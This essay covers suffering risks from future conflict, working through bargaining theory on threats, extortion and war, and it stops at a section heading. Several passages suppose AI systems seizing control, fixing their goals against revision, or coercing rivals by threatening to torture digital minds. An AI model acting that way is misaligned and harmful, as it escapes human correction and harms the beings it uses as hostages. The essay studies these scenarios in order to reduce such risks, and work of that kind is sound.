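# Conflict, threats and torture as sources of suffering in the long-run future

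## The argument that future conflict could cause vast suffering

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of events that cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. Since about 2011, a small group of researchers has tried to work out how such events could happen, and several now consider conflict one of the most worrying possible causes. They worry that if powerful groups have opposed aims, some might cause suffering, or threaten to cause it, to get their way. Other writers expect the future to be good on the whole, because far more agents want happiness than misery.

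### Judging actions by the far future

Longtermists think that an action's effects over thousands or millions of years should often count for more than its effects within a lifetime or two. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, splits this position into a moral claim and a practical one. The moral claim is that future beings matter too, and that they may make up the large majority of all the beings who matter. The practical claim is that people alive now can predictably make those beings' lives better or worse.

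The practical claim is easier to doubt. An action's effects a million years from now depend on countless events that nobody can foresee, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. Longtermists reply that some conditions last for a very long time once established. One example would be an artificial intelligence (AI) that had taken control and protected its own goals from revision. They argue that someone who wanted to influence the far future would then only have to foresee which lasting condition the world was heading towards over the next few decades. DiGiovanni grants that it may still be very hard to tell which of these conditions would lead to more suffering.

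Much of the interest in this argument comes from how many minds the future could contain. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite two published estimates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that a single star might support 10²⁵ minds, and Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg concluded that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. These are estimates of what physics might permit, not forecasts. Still, if only one in a trillion of the minds around one such star lived in torment, that would be ten trillion minds, more than a thousand times the number of people now alive.

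Figures of that size assume digital minds, which run on computer hardware instead of in bodies. Brian Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) notes that life on a planet's surface captures a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so a civilisation that harvested more of it could run vastly more computation than biology does. Unless very little of that computation involved suffering, total suffering would rise. Tomasik's personal estimate was a probability of about 70 per cent that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduces. This estimate counts only suffering, so a reader could accept it and still welcome settling space for the happiness it would bring.

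Philosophers disagree about whether a digital mind could feel anything. Some theories of consciousness allow it, and Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, take seriously a future society in which some digital minds are sentient. If those theories are wrong, far fewer future beings could suffer, because biological beings need habitable planets. Tomasik cites estimates that making one planet habitable would take at least thousands of years.

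### What counts as an s-risk

The definition at the start of this section comes from David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). "Significant" means significant relative to the suffering expected in the future, counting only suffering that someone's actions could affect. An earlier definition, which Sotala and Gloor still used in 2017, required severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". A galaxy full of planets much like present-day Earth might meet that definition simply because there are so many of them. The relative definition is stricter because it covers only events that would make a large difference to the total.

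An s-risk need not be an existential risk, which is a risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out or permanently lose most of its potential. Althaus and Gloor imagine a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals, to which some event adds 10²⁵ unhappy ones. The event is an s-risk even though civilisation survives and most of its members flourish. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, does not count factory farming as an s-risk, because an s-risk would have to exceed today's suffering by several orders of magnitude.

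Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a side effect of pursuing some other aim. For example, a civilisation might run enormous numbers of detailed research simulations containing minds that can suffer, and not care enough to find another method. A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent. Wild animal suffering would be an example if it were common on many planets, though Baumann would call it incidental if human settlers had brought the animals there. In an agential s-risk, somebody causes the suffering on purpose, as a sadistic ruler with advanced technology might.

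Conflict, threats and torture are mainly agential s-risks. Baumann includes sadism, hatred of outsiders and vengeance in this category, along with large-scale war and threats made to force the other side to yield. All of these involve deliberate harm, but the motives vary. A sadist wants the victim to suffer, while a threatener may want only a concession and be indifferent to the victim's pain. If the target refuses and the threatener goes ahead, the suffering is still deliberate, so agential s-risks could arise even in a future with hardly any cruel agents.

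### Expected value and the problem of small probabilities

Researchers compare such dangers by their expected value, multiplying the size of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose an accident has a 50 per cent chance of happening and would cause 10 units of suffering, while a conflict has a 1 per cent chance and would cause 10,000 units. The expected suffering is 0.5 × 10 = 5 units from the accident and 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 units from the conflict. By this measure the conflict is twenty times as important, although it will very probably never happen.

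The weak point is the probability assigned to conflict. If it were one in 10,000, the expected suffering from conflict would be 1 unit and the ranking would flip. There is no record of past cases that anyone could use to tell the two probabilities apart.

Published judgements differ on how likely s-risks are. Sotala and Gloor argue that s-risks are comparable to human extinction in both probability and severity. In *S-risks*, a problem profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the staff guess that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction. DiGiovanni, who favours work on s-risks, says much the same of the worst s-risks. Some of this gap comes from definitions, because the 80,000 Hours staff apply their low estimate only to futures worse than extinction. They think it quite plausible that a large future will contain more suffering than Earth has ever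 seen.

The rest of the gap comes from how one adds up scenarios. Althaus and Gloor point out that many separate routes lead to vast suffering, so the chance of at least one occurring may be fairly high even if each is improbable. They add that people tend to underestimate such combined probabilities. This arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show that any particular route is likely, so the route through threats and conflict needs separate support.

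### Where the idea came from

Tomasik's first list of ways in which space colonisation might multiply suffering included the spread of wild animals, simulations containing sentient beings, computer subroutines that might feel something like pain, and unforeseen possibilities, but not threats. War appeared only as something that an AI might simulate in great detail while planning. Tomasik did discuss conflict between value systems, but as a practical matter for people living now. Tomasik advised those who most want to prevent suffering to bargain with supporters of space settlement instead of opposing them, so that settlement could go ahead with stronger safeguards. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) extended this idea to any agents with different values who compete for power.

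Over the following years, extortion went from a minor concern to a central one. In 2016, Althaus and Gloor gave it one sentence, noting that in a conflict between a compassionate faction and an uncompassionate one, the uncompassionate faction could use the prospect of terrible outcomes as leverage. A year later, Sotala and Gloor listed extortion among the ways a superintelligent AI might come to mistreat simulated minds. Baumann's typology then made deliberate harm a separate category.

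The decisive step was a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, formerly the Foundational Research Institute. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, set out a programme for preventing destructive conflict and coercion among very capable AI systems and the people who use them. When they introduced the agenda, the Center's researchers said they chose this focus because strategic threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AI agents or by people with AI help, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. In March 2021 the Center repeated this judgement for several agential s-risks, but conceded that "some very smart people disagree" about how likely catastrophic conflict between AI systems is.

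The claim is about expected suffering, so someone can accept it and still think such threats are improbable. 80,000 Hours counts fewer than fifty people worldwide who work explicitly on s-risks, and few people outside this field have tested the claim. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center on Long-Term Risk still describes its research as mainly about reducing conflict and promoting cooperation where powerful AI systems are involved.

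### The argument in five premises

Put together from these writings, the argument runs as follows.

1. Powerful groups with different values will exist side by side.
2. Some of them will stand to gain by threatening what others care about.
3. Some threateners will carry out their threats, and some agents will want others to suffer whether or not they gain by it.
4. Technology will make suffering cheap to produce on a large scale.
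5. The resulting suffering could weigh heavily against the good in the future.

The third premise combines two dangers, threats and cruelty, and an objection that rules out threats may not rule out cruelty. Threats require at least two parties, one of which cares about something the other can damage. Cruelty could flourish even under a single ruler whom nobody can challenge, because it requires only an agent with the wish and the means.

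A threat is roughly a commitment to do something the target dislikes unless the target gives in. Many agents can be threatened with suffering because they care about it, even when they would never feel it themselves. Sotala and Gloor noticed that this creates a problem for one AI safety measure. One might give a powerful AI a simple backup goal, such as reducing suffering, in case its main goal failed. But if other powerful AIs existed, they would then have a reason to create suffering, or threaten to, in order to coerce it.

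A threat can benefit the agent who makes it without ever being carried out. Clifton compares an executed threat to a war: the threatener uses up resources to do the harm and may face retaliation, so both sides would have done better to settle. Whether very capable agents would still fail to settle is probably the hardest question in the argument. Clifton adds that the losses from failed bargaining may grow massively as the parties become more capable, which links the third premise to the fourth. If an AI can copy a digital mind as easily as any other program, the scale of a punishment is no longer limited by the number of victims who already exist.

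How bad things would have to get for the fifth premise to hold depends on one's moral views. Sotala and Gloor distinguish three grades of severity. In the mildest, a small fraction of a huge population suffers terribly, enough to exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. In the second, more people at some point in time lead mostly miserable lives than mostly happy ones. In the worst, this is true of everyone who will ever live, taken together. A classical utilitarian, who counts happiness and suffering as equal and opposite, might accept the first two if they came with a much larger amount of happiness, but would always reject the third. People with a suffering-focused view, on which preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, may find the mildest grade bad enough. The argument doesn't require the future to be mostly bad. Althaus and Gloor expect it to hold more happiness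 than suffering, if one weighs extremes of each equally.

The first premise is simple enough to assess here, and the sections below examine the others in turn.

DiGiovanni argues that if settlers leave for other stars before humanity has thought through its moral disagreements, the distances between the resulting civilisations could make it very hard for them to coordinate later, and each might well keep the values it started with. This division might not arise if a singleton forms, which is Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. An AI that outcompeted every rival and then fixed its goals in place could become one. Sotala and Gloor consider this the most likely way for a singleton to form, and doubt that alternatives such as a world government will arrive soon.

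A secure singleton would have nobody within reach to threaten, and nobody could threaten it. Clifton accepts that a single dominant actor should, on the face of it, make conflict less likely, but only after the contest for dominance is over. Scholars of international relations have also never agreed on whether concentrated power is safer than dispersed power. Tomasik relays a more remote possibility, that an AI controlling everything descended from Earth might one day meet competitors from elsewhere in the universe. On balance, the first premise looks plausible for at least some period of the future, perhaps a short one. If one agent took over early and permanently, most of the argument about threats would no longer apply, and the rest would depend on whether that agent was cruel.

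## What a threat is and when it pays to make one

The second premise of the argument is that some powerful groups will stand to gain by threatening what others care about. Whether they will depends on what counts as a threat and what people lose by making one. Economists worked out much of the theory in the 1950s with nuclear war in mind, but they often used smaller-scale crimes as examples.

In December 1958 an elderly woman in New York passed a bank teller a note saying that the glass in front of her held acid, and that she would throw it in his face unless he gave her what she wanted. He gave her $3,420. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a lecture given the following March, analysed such encounters as a game in which the victim can comply or resist, and the threatener can accept a refusal or punish it. If the teller had refused, throwing the acid would have brought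 the woman no money and probably a longer sentence, so she had to make him believe that she might do it anyway. Ellsberg listed four ways to do this: binding oneself irrevocably, staking something that one would forfeit by backing down, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and seeming (or being) irrational.

### Threats, warnings and offers

A threat is a commitment to do something that the target dislikes, and that the threatener would not otherwise do, unless the target makes a concession. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) uses nearly the same definition. In its example, Alice announces that she will spend $100 on negative advertising about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. She has no other use for the advertisements, and if Bob stays, she may waste $100 only to harm him.

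"Would not otherwise do" can mean two things. In Alice's case, it refers to what she would do if she had nothing to demand. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) instead considers what the threatener would prefer once the target has refused, and uses the word "threat" only for acts the threatener would then rather not carry out. The two tests usually give the same answer, but they give different answers for a vengeful agent who would never have hurt the target unprompted but would enjoy doing so after a refusal. Such an agent makes a threat by the first test but only gives a warning by Schelling's. The first test is more useful for working out how much suffering conflict could cause, because the harm would not have happened without the demand.

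A warning tells the other party about incentives one already has. Schelling says a householder who "threatens" to call the police on a trespasser is giving a warning, because he has good reason to call them, but counts talk of shooting the trespasser as a threat. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, he applies the same distinction to states. A state that says it will fight if attacked is describing its own interests, while one that promises massive retaliation for small encroachments is announcing something it would have no reason to do when the time came. A warning that works also leaves both sides better off, since neither wanted the fight.

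A promise commits its maker to something the other side welcomes. The maker bears the burden of carrying out a promise when it succeeds, but of carrying out a threat when it fails. Most threats also include a promise. The teller would have had no reason to pay if he had expected acid in his face either way, so the robber also had to convince him that paying would keep him safe.

Plain fighting needs no decision from the other side. A burglar who empties a bank's safe at night gets the money whatever the teller decides. Punishment responds to something the other party has already done, and the punisher may want nothing in return. It becomes part of a threat when someone announces it beforehand to change what the other party does.

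Extortion is a threat that aims to extract something, such as money or territory, that the threatener would not otherwise have received. Its payoffs resemble those of trade. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that the two sides are in effect negotiating what the target will give up to stop the threat from being carried out, and that both do better if they agree. Unlike trade, which leaves both parties better off than they would have been by default, extortion threatens to leave one of them worse off.

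### The baseline problem

Whether a proposal is a threat then depends on the default, which can be hard to settle when someone says "pay me or I'll stop helping you". Suppose a neighbour has driven a colleague to work for free for years, and now refuses to continue unless the colleague pays for petrol. Robert Nozick, in his 1969 essay "Coercion", compared a proposal with the normal and expected course of events. The colleague expected free lifts, so by this baseline the neighbour is making a threat.

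According to *Coercion* (2026), a university ethics handout, Harry Frankfurt objected that Nozick's baseline is often unstable. A merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before, yet is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt suggested a "subtraction baseline", which is roughly how things would stand if the proposer weren't involved. Without the neighbour there would be no lift, so the request for petrol money is an offer.

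Subtraction gives the wrong answer when the proposer already owes the help. Suppose a publicly funded pharmacist who must dispense a medicine free of charge demands $50 for it. Under subtraction, the demand counts as an offer, because the patient would have no medicine without the pharmacist. Most people would call it extortion, because the patient was entitled to the medicine for free.

Whether a proposal counts as a threat can also depend on whether it is compared with what the recipient expects or with what they are owed. Nozick imagined an owner who beats a slave every day and then proposes to skip a beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how the slave ought to be treated. Nozick's solution was to use whichever course of events the recipient would prefer, here the one without beatings, and critics have attacked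 the weight this gives to the recipient's preferences. Scott Anderson's *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* explains that most philosophical work since Nozick has defined coercion by how a proposal changes the target's situation, which typically requires a baseline.

People who study bargaining between agents with different values tend to focus on motives rather than entitlement. Baumann suggests that the default might be what an agent would have done if it were simply maximising its own utility. A commenter on the forum post *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* proposes something similar, which is what the agent would do if it did not think its counterpart responded to incentives. By either standard, a neighbour is making a threat if they like the company and would have kept driving for nothing, but an offer if they were about to stop anyway.

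This test is the best suited to s-risks, because it picks out harm that one party arranges only because another will give something up to prevent it. Its drawback is that motives are hard to see. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives buying a caged bird to set it free as an example of a purchase made for moral reasons. If the seller caught the bird for the pet trade, the buyer has made a reasonable trade. In parts of Asia, however, trappers catch wild birds because people will pay to release them as an act of merit. A buyer who sees only the caged bird can't tell why it was caught.

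### Deterrence and criminal law

Nuclear deterrence fits the definition of a threat. A state may gain nothing by destroying an attacker's cities after a nuclear attack, but it commits to doing so in advance, hoping to prevent the attack. Ellsberg accepted the comparison with crime and described both blackmail and deterrence as coercion. However, a deterring state wants its rival to leave things as they are, whereas the bank robber wanted the teller to hand something over. This difference depends on both sides recognising the same status quo. The forum essay *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes two superpowers in a contest that has no clear default state and that neither can leave. In that situation, extortion and brinkmanship are essentially the same.

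Criminal penalties are also threats, at least partly. A state may imprison some people simply to keep them off the streets, and in those cases the penalty is only a warning. But prison is expensive, and much of its purpose is to deter people who have not yet committed a crime. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis 2022) lists heavy prison sentences alongside terrorism as present-day examples of threats.

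Many readers will think it unfair to group law enforcement with extortion. Baumann suggests this is because the practice of extortion makes most people worse off, so they condemn it, whereas most people gain from living under enforced laws. For example, some countries punish bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. Technically, the state extorts help from a pure egoist who would otherwise have walked past, but the average person has good reason to support such a law. The word "threat" therefore describes a mechanism that has some uses worth keeping.

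The threatened act need not be wrong in itself. *Competing Theories of Blackmail*, by Robinson, Cahill and Bartels, describes blackmail as the crime of threatening to do something that would be legal to do. In many places, it is legal to tell a woman about her husband's affair but a crime to demand $10,000 from him for keeping quiet. A future legal system that banned only harmful acts would not cover such threats.

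### When a threat pays

Suppose that the demand is worth D to the threatener. If the target refuses, carrying out the threat costs the threatener c and harms the target by h. The target gives in with probability p. Suppose also that the threatener always carries out the threat after a refusal and never does so after a concession. The expected gain from threatening is then pD − (1 − p)c, which beats doing nothing when

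pD > (1 − p)c, or equivalently p > c / (c + D).

Schelling derived a condition of the same form, using the probability that the threat fails. The expected harm from executed threats is (1 − p)h.

If D = 10, c = 1 and h = 100, the threatener expects to gain from the threat when the target gives in more than one time in eleven. Just above that rate, the expected harm from carrying out the threat is 10/11 × 100, or about 91, although the threatener expects to gain almost nothing.

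| Chance that the target gives in | Threatener's expected gain from threatening | Expected value handed over | Expected executed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.45 (so no threat) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 11 (about 9%) | 0 | 0.9 | 91 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 5 | 50 |
| 90% | 8.9 | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.89 | 9.9 | 1 |

Expected harm is zero until the target gives in often enough to make the threat profitable. At that point it jumps to its highest level, even though the target still refuses nearly always, and it falls as the target gives in more often. Anthis notes, as a reason for hope, that threats may only rarely need to be carried out. The bottom row shows such a case, but expected harm also depends on the size of the threatened harm. If h were 10,000 instead of 100, a target who gave in 99 per cent of the time would still face an expected harm of 100.

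The harm h does not appear in the threatener's condition. A threatener who is indifferent to the victims cares about h only because it affects how likely the target is to give in. Ellsberg's analysis of the target's choice shows why, and Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion* gives a numerical example. Suppose the teller would lose 20 by complying, nothing by resisting if the robber is bluffing, and 100 if the robber uses the acid. The teller should comply if the chance of punishment is above 20/100, or one in five, a threshold that Ellsberg called the critical risk. If the teller would lose 1,000 from the punishment instead, the critical risk would be one in fifty, so the teller should comply even if the robber were very probably bluffing.

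Schelling saw little reason for threateners to hold back from enormous threats. A threat that works is never carried out, so making it larger than necessary loses the threatener nothing unless the target stops believing it. The main reason for restraint is that the threat might fail, when carrying it out would also harm the threatener. Suppose a threat has a one in five chance of failing, and the threatener would gain 1 if it succeeded and lose 8 by carrying it out. The expected result is 0.8 − 0.2 × 8 = −0.8, so the threat is not worth making. The threatener could instead threaten a 25 per cent chance of carrying it out. If the target still gave in as often, the expected result would be 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.25 × 8 = 0.4. Shared damage therefore encourages smaller threats. A threatener who could multiply other beings' suffering with little extra loss to itself would have much less reason for restraint.

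### What the formula leaves out

Someone who could make a threat usually has other options besides doing nothing. If honest trade with the same target would bring in 5, the threat in the example has to earn more than 5 on average, so the required chance of success rises from 9 per cent to about 55 per cent. Any resources used to prepare the threat raise the required chance further.

Retaliation can matter even more. In Baumann's example, Alice and Bob each have $10,000, and Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself. If she demands $1,000, her threat pays if Bob gives in more than a third of the time. Now suppose Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out the threat would then cost Alice $2,500, so it would pay to make the threat only if Bob gave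 in more than 71 per cent of the time. But if Alice carried it out anyway, Bob would lose $11,000 instead of $10,000.

The formula also treats p as fixed, but larger demands bring a greater risk of war, as Sechser points out in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*. Suppose doubling the demand in the table to 20 cut the chance of the target giving in from 60 to 25 per cent. The threatener's expected gain would drop from 5.6 to 4.25, and expected harm would rise from 40 to 75. Threateners would therefore demand that much only if they misjudged the target.

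Giving in can earn a target a reputation that attracts other extortionists, so giving in to a demand for $10,000 can cost far more than $10,000. People who expect repeated threats therefore have a reason to adopt a policy of refusing. Threateners have reputations too, and carrying out one threat can make the next more believable. If that benefit were larger than what the threatener loses by carrying out the threat, c would be negative and the threat would be worth making however small the chance of success. But an extortionist may also lose trading partners. Baumann expects these side effects to hurt the threatener in most cases, but says this is far from clear.

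Finally, threats can be carried out by accident. Schelling mentions guard dogs that bite people who are not trespassing, and guns that fire before the victim has time to comply. If such accidents happened in 2 per cent of the cases where the target gave in, the expected harm to a target who gave in nine times out of ten would rise from 10 to 11.8.

### Why altruists are exposed

Someone who cares about others is easier to threaten than a wholly selfish person, who can be threatened only with harm to their own body, property or prospects. Schelling quotes a nineteenth-century history of India on the bards of Gujarat, who carried large sums of bullion through country where even a strong escort could not have protected it. If robbers approached, a bard would threaten to wound himself and, if that failed, to kill himself or his own child. The robbers usually gave way because they feared the disgrace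 and the guilt of causing a bard's death.

Altruists can be in the robbers' position with regard to everyone, because someone who cares about all suffering can be threatened through any being that can suffer. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so Alice can extract resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat animals. Anthis extends the idea to beings that do not yet exist, which a threatener might create and torture because a rival cares about them. Sotala and Gloor worry about giving an AI the backup goal of reducing suffering, as described earlier, for the same reason.

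A threatener who can create victims somewhere the target cannot reach avoids two ordinary limits on extortion. A kidnapper needs a hostage whom the target already values, and the target can try to protect likely victims. By contrast, if the target cares only about preserving great works of art, a threatener could burn the existing paintings but would then have nothing left to threaten.

Agents are most exposed to threats when few others share their concern for the potential victims. If many powerful agents care about the same victims, they can retaliate together, and the threatener may even care about those victims too. An agent who is alone in caring about some kind of digital mind has no such allies. Baumann considers this a weak argument for spreading one's values, but warns that spreading them could also make them a more attractive target.

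Caring about suffering does not always make a person easy to extort. Altruists have other uses for their resources, so Ellsberg's critical risk applies to them too. Suppose the resources a threatener demands would prevent 50 units of suffering elsewhere, and the threat is to cause 100. An altruist considering only this one threat should give in only if the chance that it will be carried out is above one half. There is no point in threatening an altruist who has nothing to hand over and no influence over anyone who does.

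Altruists lose resources when a threat works, and the victims suffer when it fails. In the table above, raising the chance of giving in from one in eleven to 99 per cent cuts expected harm from 91 to 1 but raises the expected value handed over from 0.9 to 9.9. Forethought's essay suggests that the loss of resources could be serious by itself. People with the best values may be less willing than others to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat. The essay is not based on close study of threats, by its own account, and little public work exists, partly because researchers fear that spreading the ideas could make threats more common. Executed threats are the direct concern for a forecast of future suffering, but the lost resources also matter, because altruists might have used them to prevent suffering elsewhere, and they would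 now belong to someone willing to cause it.

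## Why capable bargainers might still fight or carry out threats

The third premise of the argument is that some threateners will carry out their threats. This is puzzling if both sides bargain well, because an executed threat, like a war, leaves both worse off than a settlement would have. Political scientists have studied this puzzle about war for decades. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders would ever fight when war destroys part of what they are fighting over. Researchers who study conflict between AI systems have built on his answer.

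### Why some agreement should beat fighting

Suppose two states, A and B, both claim a prize worth 100. A would win a war 80 per cent of the time, and fighting would cost each side 10. A can then expect 80 − 10 = 70 from war, and B can expect 20 − 10 = 10. Together they expect 80 from war, but they could divide the full 100 peacefully. Any division that gives A between 70 and 90 leaves both better off than fighting.

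The same reasoning works for other odds. If A wins with probability p, and war causes losses worth c_A to A and c_B to B, as fractions of the prize, both prefer any peaceful split in which A's share lies between p − c_A and p + c_B. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. The result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the prize is divisible.

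Fearon found three explanations that could in principle account for why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off: private information that its holder has reason to misstate, an inability to commit to an agreement, and stakes that the parties cannot divide. Many more familiar explanations of war don't answer this question. The absence of a world government explains why states are free to attack, but not why they would prefer war to a division that suits both. Even if each side expects to gain from fighting, each could gain more by settling.

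Fearon deliberately set aside wars that leaders start because they enjoy the benefits while soldiers and civilians suffer the harm. That omission matters more for s-risks than for the study of states. The beings who suffer when a threatener carries out a threat may have no part in the negotiation, and their pain widens the bargaining range only if one of the bargainers cares about it.

### Private information and the reason to misstate it

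Suppose B wrongly thinks the odds are even. B expects 50 − 10 = 40 from war, so it will offer A at most 60. A knows it would win 80 per cent of the time and expects 80 − 10 = 70, so it fights. B's true expectation from war is 10, but it could have kept 30 by offering A 70.

If A tells B that it is strong, B may not believe it, because a weaker A, with only an even chance of winning, would say the same thing to get a better offer. Suppose B knows this, thinks there is a one in five chance that A is strong, and can make one final offer. Offering 70 would satisfy even a strong A and leave B with 30. Offering 40 would satisfy only a weak A, so B would get 60 four times out of five and an expected 10 from war the rest of the time, for an average of 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50. B therefore does better with the low offer, although it brings a 20 per cent chance of war. B has not misjudged anything,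 and it would switch to the safe offer only if it thought A more than 60 per cent likely to be strong.

Fearon proved that in a simple bargaining model of this kind, statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker do not change the risk of war, at least when the side making the demand does not choose it at random. A strong state can make its claims more believable by taking steps a weak one would avoid, such as mobilising troops, but the most convincing signals are often those that make war more likely.

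In July 1914, after Germany secretly endorsed Austria's plan to crush Serbia, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures. The warning had little effect. Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and German leaders knew that Russia had reason to give such warnings whether or not it would fight.

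Secrets about strength can be just as hard to share. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian weaknesses in the region, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

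Fearon questioned how often secrets about strength cause wars. A rational leader whose opponent refuses to back down should suspect that the opponent is stronger than expected, yet Fearon knew of no clear case of a leader doing so in a crisis. Perhaps leaders disagree about their chances of winning mostly because war is complicated and people reason about it badly. If so, better reasoners might avoid many of the wars people have fought, though they would still have reason to bluff.

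Threats can fail in the same way. Ellsberg's bank teller should comply if the chance of punishment is above one in five. If he estimates it at one in ten because most such robbers are bluffing, he refuses. A robber who has committed to punishing refusals then carries out the threat.

Clifton's research agenda cites a result by the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay. If both sides know how much damage war would do to each of them but not how strong the other is, a settlement that always prevents war exists only when the damage is large enough, because the settlement has to satisfy each side however strong it is. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and each, at its strongest, would expect to win 70 per cent of the time against an opponent of unknown strength. If war does 10 units of damage to each side, each demands at least 60, which adds up to more than 100. If war does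 20 units of damage to each, each will accept 50. By the same logic, threats that do little damage to the side carrying them out should be the hardest to settle.

### Agreements that nobody can enforce

Two sides that hide nothing from each other may still fight if one of them would later have reason to break any deal they made. Suppose B is stronger today, but A will soon overtake it. The prize yields 100 this year and 100 next year, the winner of a war takes whatever remains, and B loses 10 by fighting. If B attacks now, it has a 70 per cent chance of winning and expects 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If B waits, A's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent. A can then demand all of next year's prize, because B would expect only 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 from resisting. B therefore attacks now, since waiting would give it at most 100, even if A let it have everything this year.

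A would gladly promise B 40 of next year's prize, which would leave B with 140 in total and A with 60, more than the 50 A expects from war. But next year A will have no reason to keep the promise. In this example, which simplifies Fearon's model, B fears the peace it would have to accept once A had grown stronger, not an attack. A rising power can sometimes avoid such a war by giving up some of the sources of its new strength, as European states did when they let rivals make compensating gains. An AI system whose abilities were growing much faster than its rivals' would be in A's position.

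An advantage from striking first can also make peace unstable. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Playing the game repeatedly doesn't help, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. Suppose the prize is worth 100, war costs each side 10, and whoever attacks first wins 65 per cent of the time. Each side then expects 55 from a surprise attack, so each needs at least 55 to keep the peace, and together they again need more than 100. Fearon doubts that this alone has caused many wars, since the European powers had lived in peace before July 1914 with much the same weapons. A smaller first-strike advantage would still narrow the range of stable deals and make the other problems harder to overcome.

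Bargainers may refuse a concession because they can't stop the other side from demanding more later. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because Finnish leaders thought Stalin would use them to press for more. Someone who pays an extortionist has the same worry. Punishing those who break an agreement may keep it in force, but a false alarm can then start a conflict that neither side wanted. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose warning system wrongly reported a nuclear launch.

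Indivisible stakes are the weakest of Fearon's three explanations for war. Only one prince could sit on the Spanish throne, but the losing side might have accepted money or territory instead. Mafia families have drawn lots for construction contracts to avoid wars. Clifton's agenda suggests a more elaborate lottery, in which both sides consult a war simulator they trust and give the whole prize to the simulated winner. In the example where A has an 80 per cent chance of winning, the lottery is worth 80 to A and 20 to B, 10 more for each than a real war.

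If A loses the lottery, it could still start a war and expect 70 from it, so the lottery only works if both sides can bind themselves to accept the result. Powell (2006) concludes that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem, not a separate cause of war.

Fearon's theory explains how rational parties could end up fighting, but it doesn't estimate how often they would. States always have secrets and always lack a higher authority to enforce their agreements, yet they are usually at peace. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The theory also gives no estimate of how often future agents would fight.

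### Incompatible commitments

Suppose now that both sides know each other's strength and can bind themselves to anything they like. They may still bind themselves to demands that cannot both be met. Clifton adds this problem to Fearon's list in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a 2022 series with Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's.)

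The standard model is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves loses face. Clifton's agenda gives these payoffs, with A's first in each pair:

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A drives on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A should drive on if it thinks the chance that B will drive on is below 10 per cent, and swerve if it thinks the chance is higher. Suppose each driver puts the other's chance of driving on at 5 per cent. Driving on then has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, compared with −0.05 for swerving. Driving on is therefore each driver's best choice given its belief, but both beliefs are wrong, and each driver loses 10.

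A threatener can commit to punishing any refusal, and a target can commit to never giving in. Either commitment works well if the other side learns of it before making its own. If both sides commit before learning of the other's commitment, the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat.

Drivers who would suffer more from a crash have more reason to be careful. If each driver would lose 1,000 in a crash, driving on would make sense only if the chance of meeting another committed driver were below one in 1,000. But if the extra harm fell on bystanders whom neither driver cared about, that threshold would stay at 10 per cent.

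Clifton's agenda describes a more careful commitment, in which an agent promises to carry out its threat only if the other side rejects a particular division of the prize. Both agents may prefer this to playing Chicken if the division gives each of them more than it could expect from that game. The method fails if they disagree about which division is right.

### The race to commit first

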